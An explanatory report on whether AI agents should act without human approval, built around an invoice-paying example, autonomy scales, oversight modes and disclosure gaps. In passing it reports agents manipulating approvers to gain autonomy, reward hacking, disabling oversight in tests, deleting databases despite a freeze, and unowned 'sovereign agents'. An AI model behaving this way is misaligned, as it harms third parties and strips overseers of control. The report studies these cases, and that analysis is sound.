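# Should AI agents be allowed to make decisions on their own? Autonomy, hype and human oversight

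## What AI agents are and what it means to let them decide

An AI agent is a program that connects a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to outside software. It plans and takes several steps towards a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and leaves any action to the user, an agent can run code, edit files, fill in web forms, send email or move money. Companies sell agents for research, programming, customer service and office work, and these products differ a good deal in how much they do without a person's approval. Whether agents should act on their own, and in which matters, is hard to discuss without separating what an agent can do, what it can access, and what it may do unasked.

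### How an agent works

Suppose a company with a few hundred suppliers gives an agent the job of paying their invoices. The agent can read the mailbox where invoices arrive, look up purchase orders in the accounting system, change supplier records, send email and submit payments to the company's bank. An accounts clerk types in the goal of paying the invoices that came in this week.

The language model only takes in text and produces text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, does the rest. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its work and has effects outside itself.

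The harness runs a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, meaning one action through outside software, such as running a command or sending an email. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a message to the user, which ends the turn.

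In the invoice case, the model's first reply might be a call that lists the unread mail. The next call opens an invoice for $4,180 from a paper supplier. Another finds the purchase order, which matches. Another fetches the supplier's record, where the bank account differs from the one on the invoice. The loop doesn't specify what happens next, so the model's next output could be a question to the clerk, an email to the supplier, a change to the record or a payment to the new account. An agent "decides" when this output determines the next action and no person has approved it. The word doesn't imply that the agent has a mind. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agent products, likewise uses "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computation.

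Because the harness carries out every tool call, it can always stop and wait for a person before acting. Doing this every time would be difficult because, as Bolin points out, a model can request hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

### Two definitions

There is no agreed definition of an agent, and marketing has stretched the word further. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, found people using it for everything from programs that answer a single prompt to customer-support systems that work through many steps. They propose defining agents as "computer software systems capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments". A context-specific plan is one the program works out for the case at hand, whereas ordinary software follows steps that a programmer wrote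 beforehand. An environment is non-deterministic when the same action can have different results. For example, a supplier may or may not answer an email.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent more simply, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted a definition it could apply to usage data. Researchers can count tool calls from the records they leave, while plans are harder to observe.

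The two definitions disagree on borderline cases. A chatbot that drafts a good plan for settling a disputed invoice, but cannot open the accounting system, arguably meets the first definition but not the second. A model that makes one web search and then answers meets the second but barely meets the first. Planning and tools both matter in deciding what to permit, because planning makes the next action hard to foresee and tools give that action consequences. This report therefore uses "agent" to mean a language model that is connected to tools, plans, and takes several steps towards a goal. Staufer and colleagues used a similar definition, which required a product to manage at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and to be able to change things on a computer as well as read them.

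### Capability, access and autonomy

Capability is what an agent can get done. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures it by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an agent can complete with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that this "time horizon" measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run alone, which is how people often read it. An agent able to finish a task that takes a person ten hours may still have to stop for approval every thirty seconds.

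An agent's access is the set of tools, accounts, files and networks it can use. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a model that can read a business expense receipt but cannot file it without tools. Limits on access can have more gaps than they appear to. Codex runs its own command-line tool inside a sandbox, a closed-off area that restricts what a command can reach, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from outside servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

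Autonomy is how much an agent decides and does without a person's approval. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish autonomy from reach. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has almost no reach, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day in the background without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to consult the user has wide reach but little autonomy.

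Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. Anthropic describes autonomy as emerging from a deployment, through the model's behaviour, the product's design and the user's supervision. Anthropic's account fits the invoice agent better. The vendor may ship it with approval required for every payment, and the clerk may switch approval off in the third week. The agent then decides far more, although the model, the tools and the developer's design have not changed. Developers do control which settings exist and which is the default.

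### A scale of what the model controls

Engineers have long graded automation by level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and to the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use. For language models, Mitchell and colleagues offer five levels, adapted from earlier work. The levels rise as the model takes over control of the program from the people who write and use it. The last column of the table applies them to invoices.

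| Level | What the model determines | Who controls what | The invoice program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the flow of the program | People control all of it | Prints a summary of each invoice |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | People: how each function works. System: when it runs | Sorts invoices into "pay" and "query"; fixed code handles each pile |
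| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | People: what functions do. System: how they run | Picks the payment function and fills in supplier, amount and account |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to go on, and what to do next | People: which functions exist. System: which to use, when and how | Reads, looks up, emails and pays, in any order, until the batch is done |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | The system | Has no tool for a supplier's website, so writes a script that logs in, and runs it |

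Agents, as defined here, start at the fourth level, where the loop begins. The step from there to the fifth level, which Mitchell and colleagues argue nobody should build, is larger than it looks in the table. In a multi-step agent, people still set one firm limit, the list of tools. If the company never connected a function for changing supplier records, the agent has no direct way to change them. At the fifth level, the model can write and run its own code, so only the surrounding computer system limits what it can do.

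### A scale of what the user does

Feng and colleagues also grade autonomy, but they do it by the user's role. They keep the model, the tools and the request the same and vary only what the user does. This approach works equally well for the invoice agent.

At level 1 the user is an *operator*. The clerk works through the invoices and asks the agent for help, perhaps to find the purchase order for one of them. The agent may suggest a payment but makes it only after the clerk agrees.

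At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan for the week's batch of invoices. The clerk edits the plan, gives the agent the routine invoices and keeps the disputed ones. Both work in parallel, and the clerk can take over a half-finished entry at any time.

At level 3, the user is a *consultant* and the agent leads. It works through the batch and asks the clerk for knowledge and preferences, such as whether the company would rather pay early for a discount or keep its cash. The clerk can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to take over the work directly.

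Level 4 makes the user an *approver*. The agent turns to the clerk only when something blocks it, such as a missing password, a failure it cannot get past, or an action that needs a sign-off. The company might require approval for payments above $1,000 and for any change of bank details, and let the agent do everything else without asking. While a level 3 agent might ask how to handle the paper supplier's new account number, a level 4 agent decides how and asks the clerk only to approve or reject its decision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists three open problems with this level. The first two are how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to raise, and how to keep the approver from approving everything without scrutiny. The third is that a misaligned agent, meaning one whose objective runs against the user's, could gradually talk an inattentive approver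 into risky actions and so gain more autonomy. Developers would need ways to detect and prevent that.

At level 5, the user is an *observer*. The agent pays every invoice and works around any obstacles. The clerk can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Staufer and colleagues applied these levels to the 30 products in their index. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. On business platforms, people configure an agent at level 1 or 2, but once live it often runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change. A single product can also cover most of the range, so a user typing into a familiar chat window may not expect a request to end in a purchase.

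### What each scale leaves out

Suppose two copies of the invoice agent are identical except that only the first waits for the clerk's approval before each payment. On the code-based scale of Mitchell and colleagues, both are multi-step agents because a model controls the loop in both. Feng and colleagues would put the first at level 4 and the second at or near level 5. The code-based scale does not capture this difference, which is the one a finance director cares about most.

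Suppose two copies run without supervision. One can only use the five tools the company connected, while the other can write and run its own programs. Both are level 5 by the user's role, although the second could do things that nobody at the company had listed or considered. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI agent. An invoice agent could therefore be at level 4, with another AI agent approving every large payment and no human involved.

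The most ambiguous term is "fully autonomous". In one scheme it means the agent can write and run new code, and in the other it means the user can only watch or switch the agent off. A programming agent that writes scripts but waits for approval before running each one is near the top of the first scale and well below the top of the second. This ambiguity probably explains why *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and benchmarks, repeats the view that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, even though Staufer and colleagues had already rated products on the market at level 5.

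Neither scale measures the stakes, such as whether the bank caps the agent at $500 a day or at $5 million. Stein, Cihon and colleagues partly address this in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* by scoring an agent's code on its possible impact and the oversight built into it. Feng and colleagues object that code does not show how people and agents interact in use. The clerk who switches off approval in week three is one example.

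### In the loop and on the loop

Two ways of supervising agents come up throughout the debate. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make a decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, allows both. Anthropic says that users approve each action in advance by default, but can turn on automatic approval and still watch and interrupt.

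Oversight can differ from one action to the next within the same agent. Anthropic lets users of its apps mark each kind of action as always allowed, subject to approval or blocked. In its Plan Mode, the person is in the loop for the plan and on the loop while the agent carries it out. Among the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, four browser agents asked for approval only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments, and five products offered a "watch mode" for following critical actions live.

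Whether the clerk should approve the invoice agent's actions beforehand or only watch them depends on what the clerk can undo. A wrong entry in a supplier record is easy to correct an hour later, so watching may be enough. But money transferred to a fraudster's account may be gone before anyone sees the transfer in the log, and then only approval beforehand would have helped. If nobody reads the log until Monday, the clerk is not on the loop in any useful sense, even if the product's settings say otherwise.

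In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes a benchmark-based estimate that by late 2026 the strongest agents could complete self-contained tasks that would take a person 30 to 40 hours. Naam estimates that on real work inside AI companies, agents succeed four times out of five on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google, less than a thirtieth of the length that benchmark scores imply at the same success rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that when METR examined Anthropic between August and October, staff said research advanced mainly with AI assistance and seldom through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that such contributions would soon play a larger part.

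## The arguments for and against autonomous decisions

Whether the clerk should approve the invoice agent's payments is part of a wider dispute about agent autonomy. At one end, Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build agents at the top of their scale, where the model writes and runs its own code. Those on the other side mostly argue for autonomy in particular decisions that people make too slowly, too expensively, or worse than an agent would, rather than for full autonomy everywhere.

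### The case for a ban

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument of Mitchell and colleagues runs:

1. Risks to people grow as people hand over more control to an agent.
2. An agent that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints could override human control altogether.
3. The harms that could follow include loss of life, and one harm can lead to others, as when a hijacked agent leaks data that criminals then use against the victim.
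4. Full autonomy offers no clear benefit to set against these harms, while semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control, have a better balance of benefit and risk.
5. So developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

The argument depends mostly on Premise 1, which Mitchell and colleagues support with a review of products and literature. They collected statements about what agents are, what they can do and what good or harm they might cause, drawing on product pages, industry surveys, case studies, news articles and research. They sorted these under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency, and considered how greater autonomy would affect each one.

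Mitchell and colleagues found three patterns. *Inherent* risks come from the underlying language model and exist at every level of autonomy. For example, a model can get facts wrong whether it is summarising an invoice or paying it. *Amplified* risks grow with autonomy. A misread total is easy to correct in a summary, but a multi-step agent may carry it into a payment and then into an email to the supplier. They put privacy, safety and security among the values at amplified risk. In the *countervailing* pattern, more autonomy brings both more benefit and more risk. An agent that needs less guidance gets through more work, but correcting a chain of its errors can take a long time.

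Premise 4 is hard to reconcile with the paper's own value-by-value table, which lists complete automation of complex processes as a benefit of full autonomy. For many buyers, that is the main reason to want an agent. Mitchell and colleagues may still be right that the benefit is not worth the risk, but they would need to weigh one against the other to show it. The review doesn't do this, because it assigns no weights to the values and its arrows show only the direction of each change, not its size.

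Their preference for semi-autonomous agents also depends on the degree of autonomy, the complexity of the task and the kind of human involvement, so they do not approve of every agent that falls short of full autonomy. One objection is that artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous by nature, and that a ban would forfeit its hoped-for benefits. They reply that even such a system should stay under some human control.

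Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, but they define a fully autonomous system differently, as one that develops its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. A programming agent that fixes the bug its user described would not be fully autonomous under this definition, however much code it ran.

They give twelve arguments against autonomous decisions. The most serious is that a system could replace the goal people gave it with one that threatens humanity. Several others concern behaviour that people may not notice in time. A model can score well in training by unintended means ("reward hacking"), and its written reasoning can leave out what shaped its answer. In some tests, models took steps to disable oversight after researchers pushed them strongly towards a goal. The remaining arguments include bias, unresolved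 ethical dilemmas, attackers who tamper with training data, job losses and blind trust.

Not all of this bears on autonomy. AI that only gives advice can also be biased or put people out of work. Adewumi and colleagues also cite a rise in AI incidents recorded by the OECD, from under 100 for some seven years to more than 600 after February 2023. But the rise followed the launch of ChatGPT, when use of all kinds of AI was growing. Their conclusion that AI needs responsible oversight follows partly from their definition of full autonomy, which already includes the lack of such oversight. They leave developers to work out what that oversight should consist of in each field.

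The point about incomplete reasoning is the most useful addition to Mitchell and colleagues' case, but it is also a problem for their remedy, because an overseer who relies on the agent's explanation can approve a bad payment.

### The 1980 false alarm

Mitchell and colleagues close with a precedent from 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people had to compare separate warning systems to discover that the alarm was false.

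The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes how the false alert happened. A computer at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, routinely sent other command centres messages giving the number of missile launches, which should have read 000. On 3 June, by the Pentagon's account, a faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so the messages reported 2 missiles and then 200. Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Commanders went no further because the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual. The error recurred three days later. Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter that some other malfunction might cause another false alert, but argued that the people reading the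 data would prevent any irreversible action.

The NORAD false alarm is a weaker precedent for AI agents than it first looks, because the computer only passed on a wrong number and people made every decision that followed, including the decision to start the engines. The alarm ended because people had a second source of information that did not depend on the faulty machine, and the time and authority to act on it. A program that compared the messages with the radar data might also have caught the mismatch. The episode is a good reason not to connect a single warning feed to a weapon, and it shows the value of taking reversible steps first.

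The incident is also weak evidence that people are a reliable safeguard. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor whose work the National Security Archive discusses, argues that the outcome could have been worse if the alert had coincided with a Soviet missile test or serious political tension. Officials might then have launched the bombers.

### The case for letting agents decide

Some decisions have to be made faster than a person can make them. In May 2024 Michael O'Hanlon, a defence scholar at the Brookings Institution, described to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a swarm of drones that defends Seoul against North Korean rockets and has to fire faster than people can choose targets. Altman replied that he had never heard anyone argue for AI launching nuclear weapons, or against AI intercepting missiles when every second counts, according to the transcript, Brookings' *Shifting Geopolitics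 in the Age of AI* (2024). The difficult cases lie between these two, and Altman's example was a plane on its way to bomb South Korea, with no time to involve a person. Such a case raises the questions of how sure the system would have to be and how many people an error might kill, which Altman left to defence experts.

One approach uses decision theory. Let *p* be the probability that the plane is an attacker. Firing is the better choice when *p* times the deaths from a successful attack exceeds (1 − *p*) times the deaths from shooting down the wrong plane. If the attack would kill 1,000 people and a misidentified airliner would carry 200, the system should fire once *p* passes 200/1,200, or about 17% (ignoring the attacker's crew). If the mistake might also start a war, with 20,000 expected deaths, the threshold rises to about 95%. Waiting can also cause harm, which has to be weighed against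 the harm from acting.

Interception is a narrow task, though, unlike open-ended office work. It shows that some decisions need automation but doesn't show that they require a language model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI in software security, argues for more autonomy in work closer to what agents do. The conditions it cites in favor include actions that are easy to reverse, an independent and tested way to check the result, too little time for competent review, and delay that helps an attacker. It would therefore let AI sort security alerts and test a software fix on a few machines first.

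Scale creates a similar problem even when no single decision is urgent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends human involvement where errors could do serious harm, but says this is often impractical, for instance in chat applications with millions of users. If the clerk has to approve thousands of payments a day, approval soon provides very little oversight.

Delay can also destroy the benefit of an agent. Mitchell and colleagues mention one that helps a blind person through busy staircases, which would be useless if a remote operator had to approve every step. Adewumi and colleagues answer the general objection that people are a bottleneck by arguing that removing them makes them redundant and takes away their sense of value. That is a serious consideration for the people who do the work, but it does little to address the concerns of those waiting for the results.

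Another argument for autonomy is that blocking an agent restricts its user's freedom. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), which is about whether websites may block agents, compares an agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient. Blocking the surrogate also blocks the patient's authority. The comparison works only within the limits the user has authorised, and it does not cover people who delegated nothing. For example, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that took another member off a waiting list while trying out a booking system, and then could not restore that person's place.

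Finally, the alternative to an agent is usually a fallible person. "Not all humans are trustworthy," Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and Amazon Web Services, says in Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) notes that even highly trained operators tire, lose attention and get used to small departures from the rules. It proposes measuring how much safer a whole workplace becomes when an agent joins it, instead of whether the agent is safe in isolation. But it proposes using the agent as an extra check on people's work, which the agent can do without making the decisions itself.

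### Advisers and deciders

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and 2024 Nobel laureate, bases a proposal on this distinction in a column for Gulf Times. With "AI as adviser", agents give people recommendations suited to their circumstances and leave the decisions to them, whereas "autonomous AI" decides on their behalf. He favours advisers, partly because people learn and find purpose by making decisions, and partly because an industry that concentrates on autonomous agents will automate more jobs.

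The reason Acemoglu considers most important concerns bargaining. When one company buys from another, both gain from a deal but disagree over the price. A buyer who never compromises can force a seller with no other customers to accept the lowest offer. People rarely go that far, because it would damage their reputation and most lack the nerve. An agent trained never to compromise has no such inhibition. If both companies use one, neither side will give way, as in a game of chicken where two drivers race towards each other and neither swerves.

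This depends on how companies train their agents, which could be trained to compromise on price. An employee with strict orders on price can also be just as stubborn. Acemoglu's argument is stronger on credibility, because a threat to walk away is more believable when the seller has no person to persuade. If the AI only advises, a person still makes the decision, and the seller can try to change their mind.

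Keeping people as deciders doesn't work for the missile battery, because it must respond before a person could act on advice. It can also fail without anyone noticing. A clerk who accepts every recommendation without reading it, an extreme case of automation bias, is no longer making the decisions, even if that is officially the clerk's job.

### Autonomy or access

Premise 1 is that risk rises with autonomy. But many examples on both sides could equally show that risk rises with what an agent can access and how serious an error there would be. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent connected to someone's bank account could drain it, but that danger comes at least as much from the connection as from the agent's autonomy. Adewumi and colleagues treat lethal weapons without responsible oversight as an existential threat at level 2 of their three levels, where a weapon adapts to its surroundings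 but does not set its own objectives.

Wang and colleagues examined 695 real incidents from two public databases to see how autonomy affects failures. They identified 12 kinds of failure, such as an error nobody notices or an action nobody can undo. They coded 453 incidents as low autonomy, where the user takes part at each step, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent leads. All 12 kinds appeared in both groups, though in different forms. Low-autonomy failures were often bad outputs that someone could still question, while high-autonomy failures were more often completed actions, which sometimes affected people who had never used the agent.

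This does not refute premise 1. Wang and colleagues note that every kind of failure appears in both groups because of how they defined their categories, and that public records do not show how common failures are. Their low-autonomy group also includes chatbots and voice assistants, so they are not comparing the same agent with close supervision and with none. Isolating the effect of autonomy would require keeping the model, tools and tasks fixed and varying only the approvals.

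Even without such an experiment, it is possible to see where autonomy enters. An agent's expected loss is roughly:

number of actions × chance that an action is wrong × chance that nobody stops it in time × cost of the error

Autonomy raises the chance that nobody stops an error, and usually the number of actions too. The agent's access and the stakes largely determine how much harm an error does. Because these quantities multiply, the same increase in autonomy matters little for an agent that sorts copies of holiday photographs and a great deal for one that can pay suppliers. Wang and colleagues describe a programming agent that deleted a company's production database and backups in about nine seconds. It used an access token that was meant for managing domain names but also allowed deletion. Requiring approval beforehand might have prevented the loss, and a token that didn't allow deletion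 would have.

Premise 1 is therefore plausible if other factors stay the same. In practice they vary a lot, and an unsupervised agent with tight limits can be safer than a supervised one with unrestricted access.

### What "beyond predefined constraints" covers

Mitchell and colleagues describe full autonomy in two ways. In their table of levels, it means that the model creates and runs new code. In their introduction, the code must also go "beyond predefined constraints". Programming agents such as Codex and Claude Code already write and run code routinely. Under the table's definition, then, they are asking developers to stop making an entire class of products that people use every day, whereas the introduction's definition would exempt a programming agent that stays inside a sandbox.

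The narrower reading is easier to defend and fits better with the paper's support for semi-autonomous systems, but it shifts the dispute to what counts as a constraint. According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), Claude Code has five permission tiers, and the most permissive has no approval gates. A user who switches to that tier moves the product closer to what the proposed ban would prohibit. Since the developer supplies every tier, a ban on *developing* fully autonomous agents would have to prohibit offering the most permissive one. Even in that tier, the user's computer may restrict which files and networks the agent can reach, and it is unclear whether that is enough of a constraint to keep the agent outside the ban.

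Constraints also differ in strength. An instruction in the prompt works only if the model follows it. Wang and colleagues cite an agent that deleted a live database despite an explicit freeze on changes. Withholding a permission limits the agent whatever the model outputs, and so does a sandbox with no gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that sandboxing makes agents much easier to oversee, but it cannot always help where a system has to act directly in the world.

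In the extreme case, an agent would have no human owner and would clearly be making decisions on its own. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports on a memo in which Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, foresees "sovereign agents" of this kind. Their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would not be stored in any single place where a person could shut the agents down. No one could revoke their access or tighten their settings. The case for a ban is strongest for these agents, because the usual alternatives need someone who can apply them.

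### An agent's errors against a person's

*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) treats the choice as a trade-off between the value of successful tasks, the cost of people's time and the cost of errors. It predicts that the best amount of human involvement will fall as AI improves, but judges that agents still needed a great deal in 2025. Invented figures for the invoice agent can illustrate the cost of errors.

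The company pays 10,000 invoices a year. The clerk gets 1 in 100 wrong and the agent 1 in 200, and an average mistake costs $400. The expected loss per invoice is therefore $4 for the clerk and $2 for the agent, so using the agent saves the company $20,000 a year, not counting wages.

Suppose also that once in 100,000 invoices, a forged message or a software fault causes the agent to send a long run of payments to the wrong account, costing $500,000. The clerk works more slowly and would probably become suspicious sooner, so the clerk's equivalent loss is $50,000 once in a million invoices.

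| Expected loss per invoice | Agent | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 1/200 × $400 = $2.00 | 1/100 × $400 = $4.00 |
| Rare large loss | 1/100,000 × $500,000 = $5.00 | 1/1,000,000 × $50,000 = $0.05 |
| Total | $7.00 | $4.05 |
| Total if a cap limits the large loss to $50,000 | $2.50 | $4.05 |

The agent makes half as many mistakes as the clerk but costs the company more on average. The large loss has slightly less than a 10% chance of happening in any one year, so in most years the agent would look twice as good as the clerk. Testing the agent until the company could be 95% confident that the rate of such losses is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 invoices without one, or thirty years of business.

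The reversal depends on the agent's rare loss being worse than the clerk's. If a fraudster could take $500,000 through the clerk just as often, the clerk's total would be $9 and the agent's would again be lower. Critics who describe a disaster caused by an agent therefore also have to show that a person in the same job would be less likely to cause it, or would cause a smaller one.

### A ban or limits

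With a cap on payments, the agent in the example is again the cheaper choice, at $2.50 per invoice. The cap removes most of the expected cost of the disaster and keeps the benefit of fewer mistakes, which a ban would give up.

Another kind of limit is to review only some of the actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works out how many. Let *a* be the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of one review and *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action. A further number, *β*, measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action is then

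(1 − *a*)*c* + *ah*(1 + *βa*)

This is lowest at *a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*), provided the result lies between 0 and 1. If a review costs $1, the harm is 30 cents and *β* is 1.5, the best value of *a* is 0.78, so people should review about a fifth of the actions. If the harm is greater than the cost of review, they should review everything. The model overstates the benefit of human review because it assumes that reviewers catch every error. It also uses averages, so it accounts for a rare disaster only if someone has included it in *h*. But it explains why the same agent might need approval for every change of bank details and for hardly any routine payments.

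*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* puts a similar idea in legal terms. It would let websites restrict agents only if the restriction serves its stated aim, no milder measure would achieve that aim, and the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. The risk must be concrete, but safety tests can establish it before anyone is harmed. A ban on all agents that run their own code would be hard to justify under the second condition, because spending caps, sandboxes and selective approval are milder and would often be enough.

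Limits don't work when nobody can cap the loss. A mistaken nuclear launch can't be undone, and the expected loss is a tiny probability times an enormous number, neither of which anyone can estimate well. A flat prohibition makes more sense there than a calculation. Some scientists also want a prohibition for AI that improves itself. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites a 2024 call for a rule that no AI system may do so without explicit human approval and assistance. This rule prohibits a particular action, so nobody has to decide which programming agents count as fully autonomous. But it requires a standard for approval, and the paper notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

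## What is claimed for agents and what is known about them

Spending caps and selective approval only work if someone can estimate how often an agent goes wrong and how much harm a failure would do. Some critics of AI agents argue that hardly anyone can make these estimates, and that enthusiasm for the technology hides how little people know. Critics often made this argument in 2025, when the large AI companies were launching their first agents. Some of its claims hold up much better than others.

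### Four claims in one argument

Spelled out, the argument is this:

1. Buyers do not know what they are buying.
2. Developers cannot predict what their agents will do.
3. Nobody can fully explain why an agent does what it does.
4. Enthusiasm for agents keeps these gaps from view.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. A company may know exactly which tasks its invoice agent performs even though no researcher can explain the model inside it. Each also needs its own kind of evidence.

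| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers do not know what they are buying | Products sold as agents that cannot plan or act | Buyers who can state a product's limits and error rate before they sign |
| Developers cannot predict behaviour | Behaviour that surprises the developer | Error rates from testing that hold up in use |
| Nobody can fully explain behaviour | Explanations that fail when researchers change the supposed cause | Explanations that correctly predict the effect of such a change |
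| Enthusiasm hides the gaps | Less disclosure or scrutiny where enthusiasm is greater, other things being equal | Promoters who publish the gaps themselves |

Predicting an agent's behavior can mean knowing how often it will make mistakes or knowing what it will do in a particular case. The invoice agent's vendor may know that the agent gets one payment in 200 wrong without knowing which payment will be next. That rate is enough to budget for routine mistakes, but it is little help in predicting how the agent will handle a kind of forged email that never came up in testing. The rare, expensive losses may well come from cases like that.

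Knowing how something works matters less when people can predict well what it will do. Doctors relied on aspirin's record in patients for about seventy years before anyone found out how it works. But an explanation helps people judge whether an old record still applies after something changes, and an agent can change whenever its vendor replaces the underlying model.

### The criticism of 2025

In *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn’t match the hype*, Lazzaro (2025) reported for Fortune that OpenAI seemed to keep changing its definition of "agent". Every company defined the word a little differently, so IT managers could not compare one product's test results with another's.

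In an essay for MIT Technology Review, *Don't let hype about AI agents get ahead of reality*, Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of the AI company AI21, called part of the problem "agentwashing" (more often written "agent washing"), which means selling ordinary automation or chatbots as agents. Shoham asked for clearer expectations about what a product does and how independently and reliably it works, but not for a rigid definition.

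In June 2025 the research firm Gartner (2025) estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell AI agents actually did. That number depends on how Gartner defines an agent, but some products were clearly mislabeled, even at large companies. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1* reports that Microsoft for months used the label "agents" for little more than prompt templates in its Copilot assistant.

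Agent washing is good evidence that buyers are confused, but it does little to show that they are in danger. A company that pays for an invoice agent and receives a fixed script has wasted money, but the script won't email a supplier unless it was programmed to. The risk is greater when a buyer thinks an assistant only answers questions but it can also spend money.

Surveys found that many customers were disappointed with AI agents. Lazzaro reported that when the market research firm CB Insights questioned more than 40 customers in March 2025, nearly half raised reliability as a concern. In October, Gartner found that 45% of marketing-technology leaders who were testing or using agents thought vendors' products fell short of the promised business performance. Neither survey shows how much misleading marketing contributed to the disappointment. Half of the leaders in Gartner's survey also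 said their own organisations lacked the technical systems and data that agents need.

Pattie Maes, a professor at the MIT Media Lab who had been discussing software agents in the press since the 1990s, had a different complaint. *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, by Rogers, quotes an early 2025 interview with WIRED in which she called some engineers "extremely naive" about how people and computers interact. She said they were optimising agents as pieces of engineering and not for the people who would use them. Users then trusted answers that they should have checked. This criticism would apply even if everyone knew exactly how often an agent failed, because a user who trusts it too much would still miss the failures.

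Not everyone in the industry oversold agents, however. Fortune (2025) reported that at a conference on agents in August 2025, researchers from companies including OpenAI and Nvidia said publicly that the technology still had a long way to go.

### What developers publish about their agents

The most detailed evidence on what outsiders can find out comes from the 2025 AI Agent Index, the survey by Staufer and colleagues that supplied the autonomy ratings given earlier. They started with 95 candidates, which they found with the help of AI research tools, and kept those that met three sets of criteria:

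- *Agency.* Besides managing several tool calls and being able to change things on a computer, as described earlier, a product had to work with little supervision and cope with instructions that leave things out.
- *Impact.* One of three signs was enough: heavy public interest (at least 10,000 searches, or 20,000 GitHub stars for open-source projects), a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer on one of several lists of leading AI companies and signatories of safety commitments.
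- *Practicality.* The product had to be open to the public, usable without software engineering skills, and general-purpose. This excluded tools that only write code or only analyse legal documents.

Thirty products remained as of 31 December 2025. Twelve were chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five were browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet, and 13 were business platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio.

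For each product, Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields in six categories: the product, the company and its accountability, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, how the agent behaves towards websites and other systems, and safety and evaluation. They used public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, and ran no tests of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. About a quarter replied, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

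They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%), including 135 of the 240 on safety, evaluation and social impact (56%). In this subset, business platforms had the most gaps (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat applications (44%).

| Finding | Products, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Developer reports results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Developer has a safety document ("system card") for the agent itself | 4 |
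| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information on testing by third parties | 23 |
| No guardrails against harmful actions documented | 9 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent documented | 20 |
| No documented practice of telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |

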